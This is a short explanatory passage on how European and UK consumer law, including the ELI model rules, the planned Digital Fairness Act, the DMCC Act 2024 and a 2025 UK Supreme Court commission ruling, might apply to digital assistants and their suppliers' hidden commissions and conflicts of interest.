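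The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and scholars, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. The rules cover whether an assistant's actions bind the consumer and how its supplier should handle conflicts of interest. They have no legal force unless lawmakers adopt them. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is meant to tackle manipulative design and unfair personalisation online. It can become law only if the European Parliament and member states agree on a text.

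In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers, including leaving out important information. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. Hidden commissions could count as a misleading omission if they affected what people bought.

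British courts may be slow to find a duty of loyalty without new legislation. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for customers, and were paid commission by the lenders, owed the customers no such duty because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interests as sellers. The court did find one customer's loan unfair under consumer credit law, partly because of a very large commission he hadn't known about. A company that advertises its assistant as working for the user would find it harder to argue that it was only a seller.
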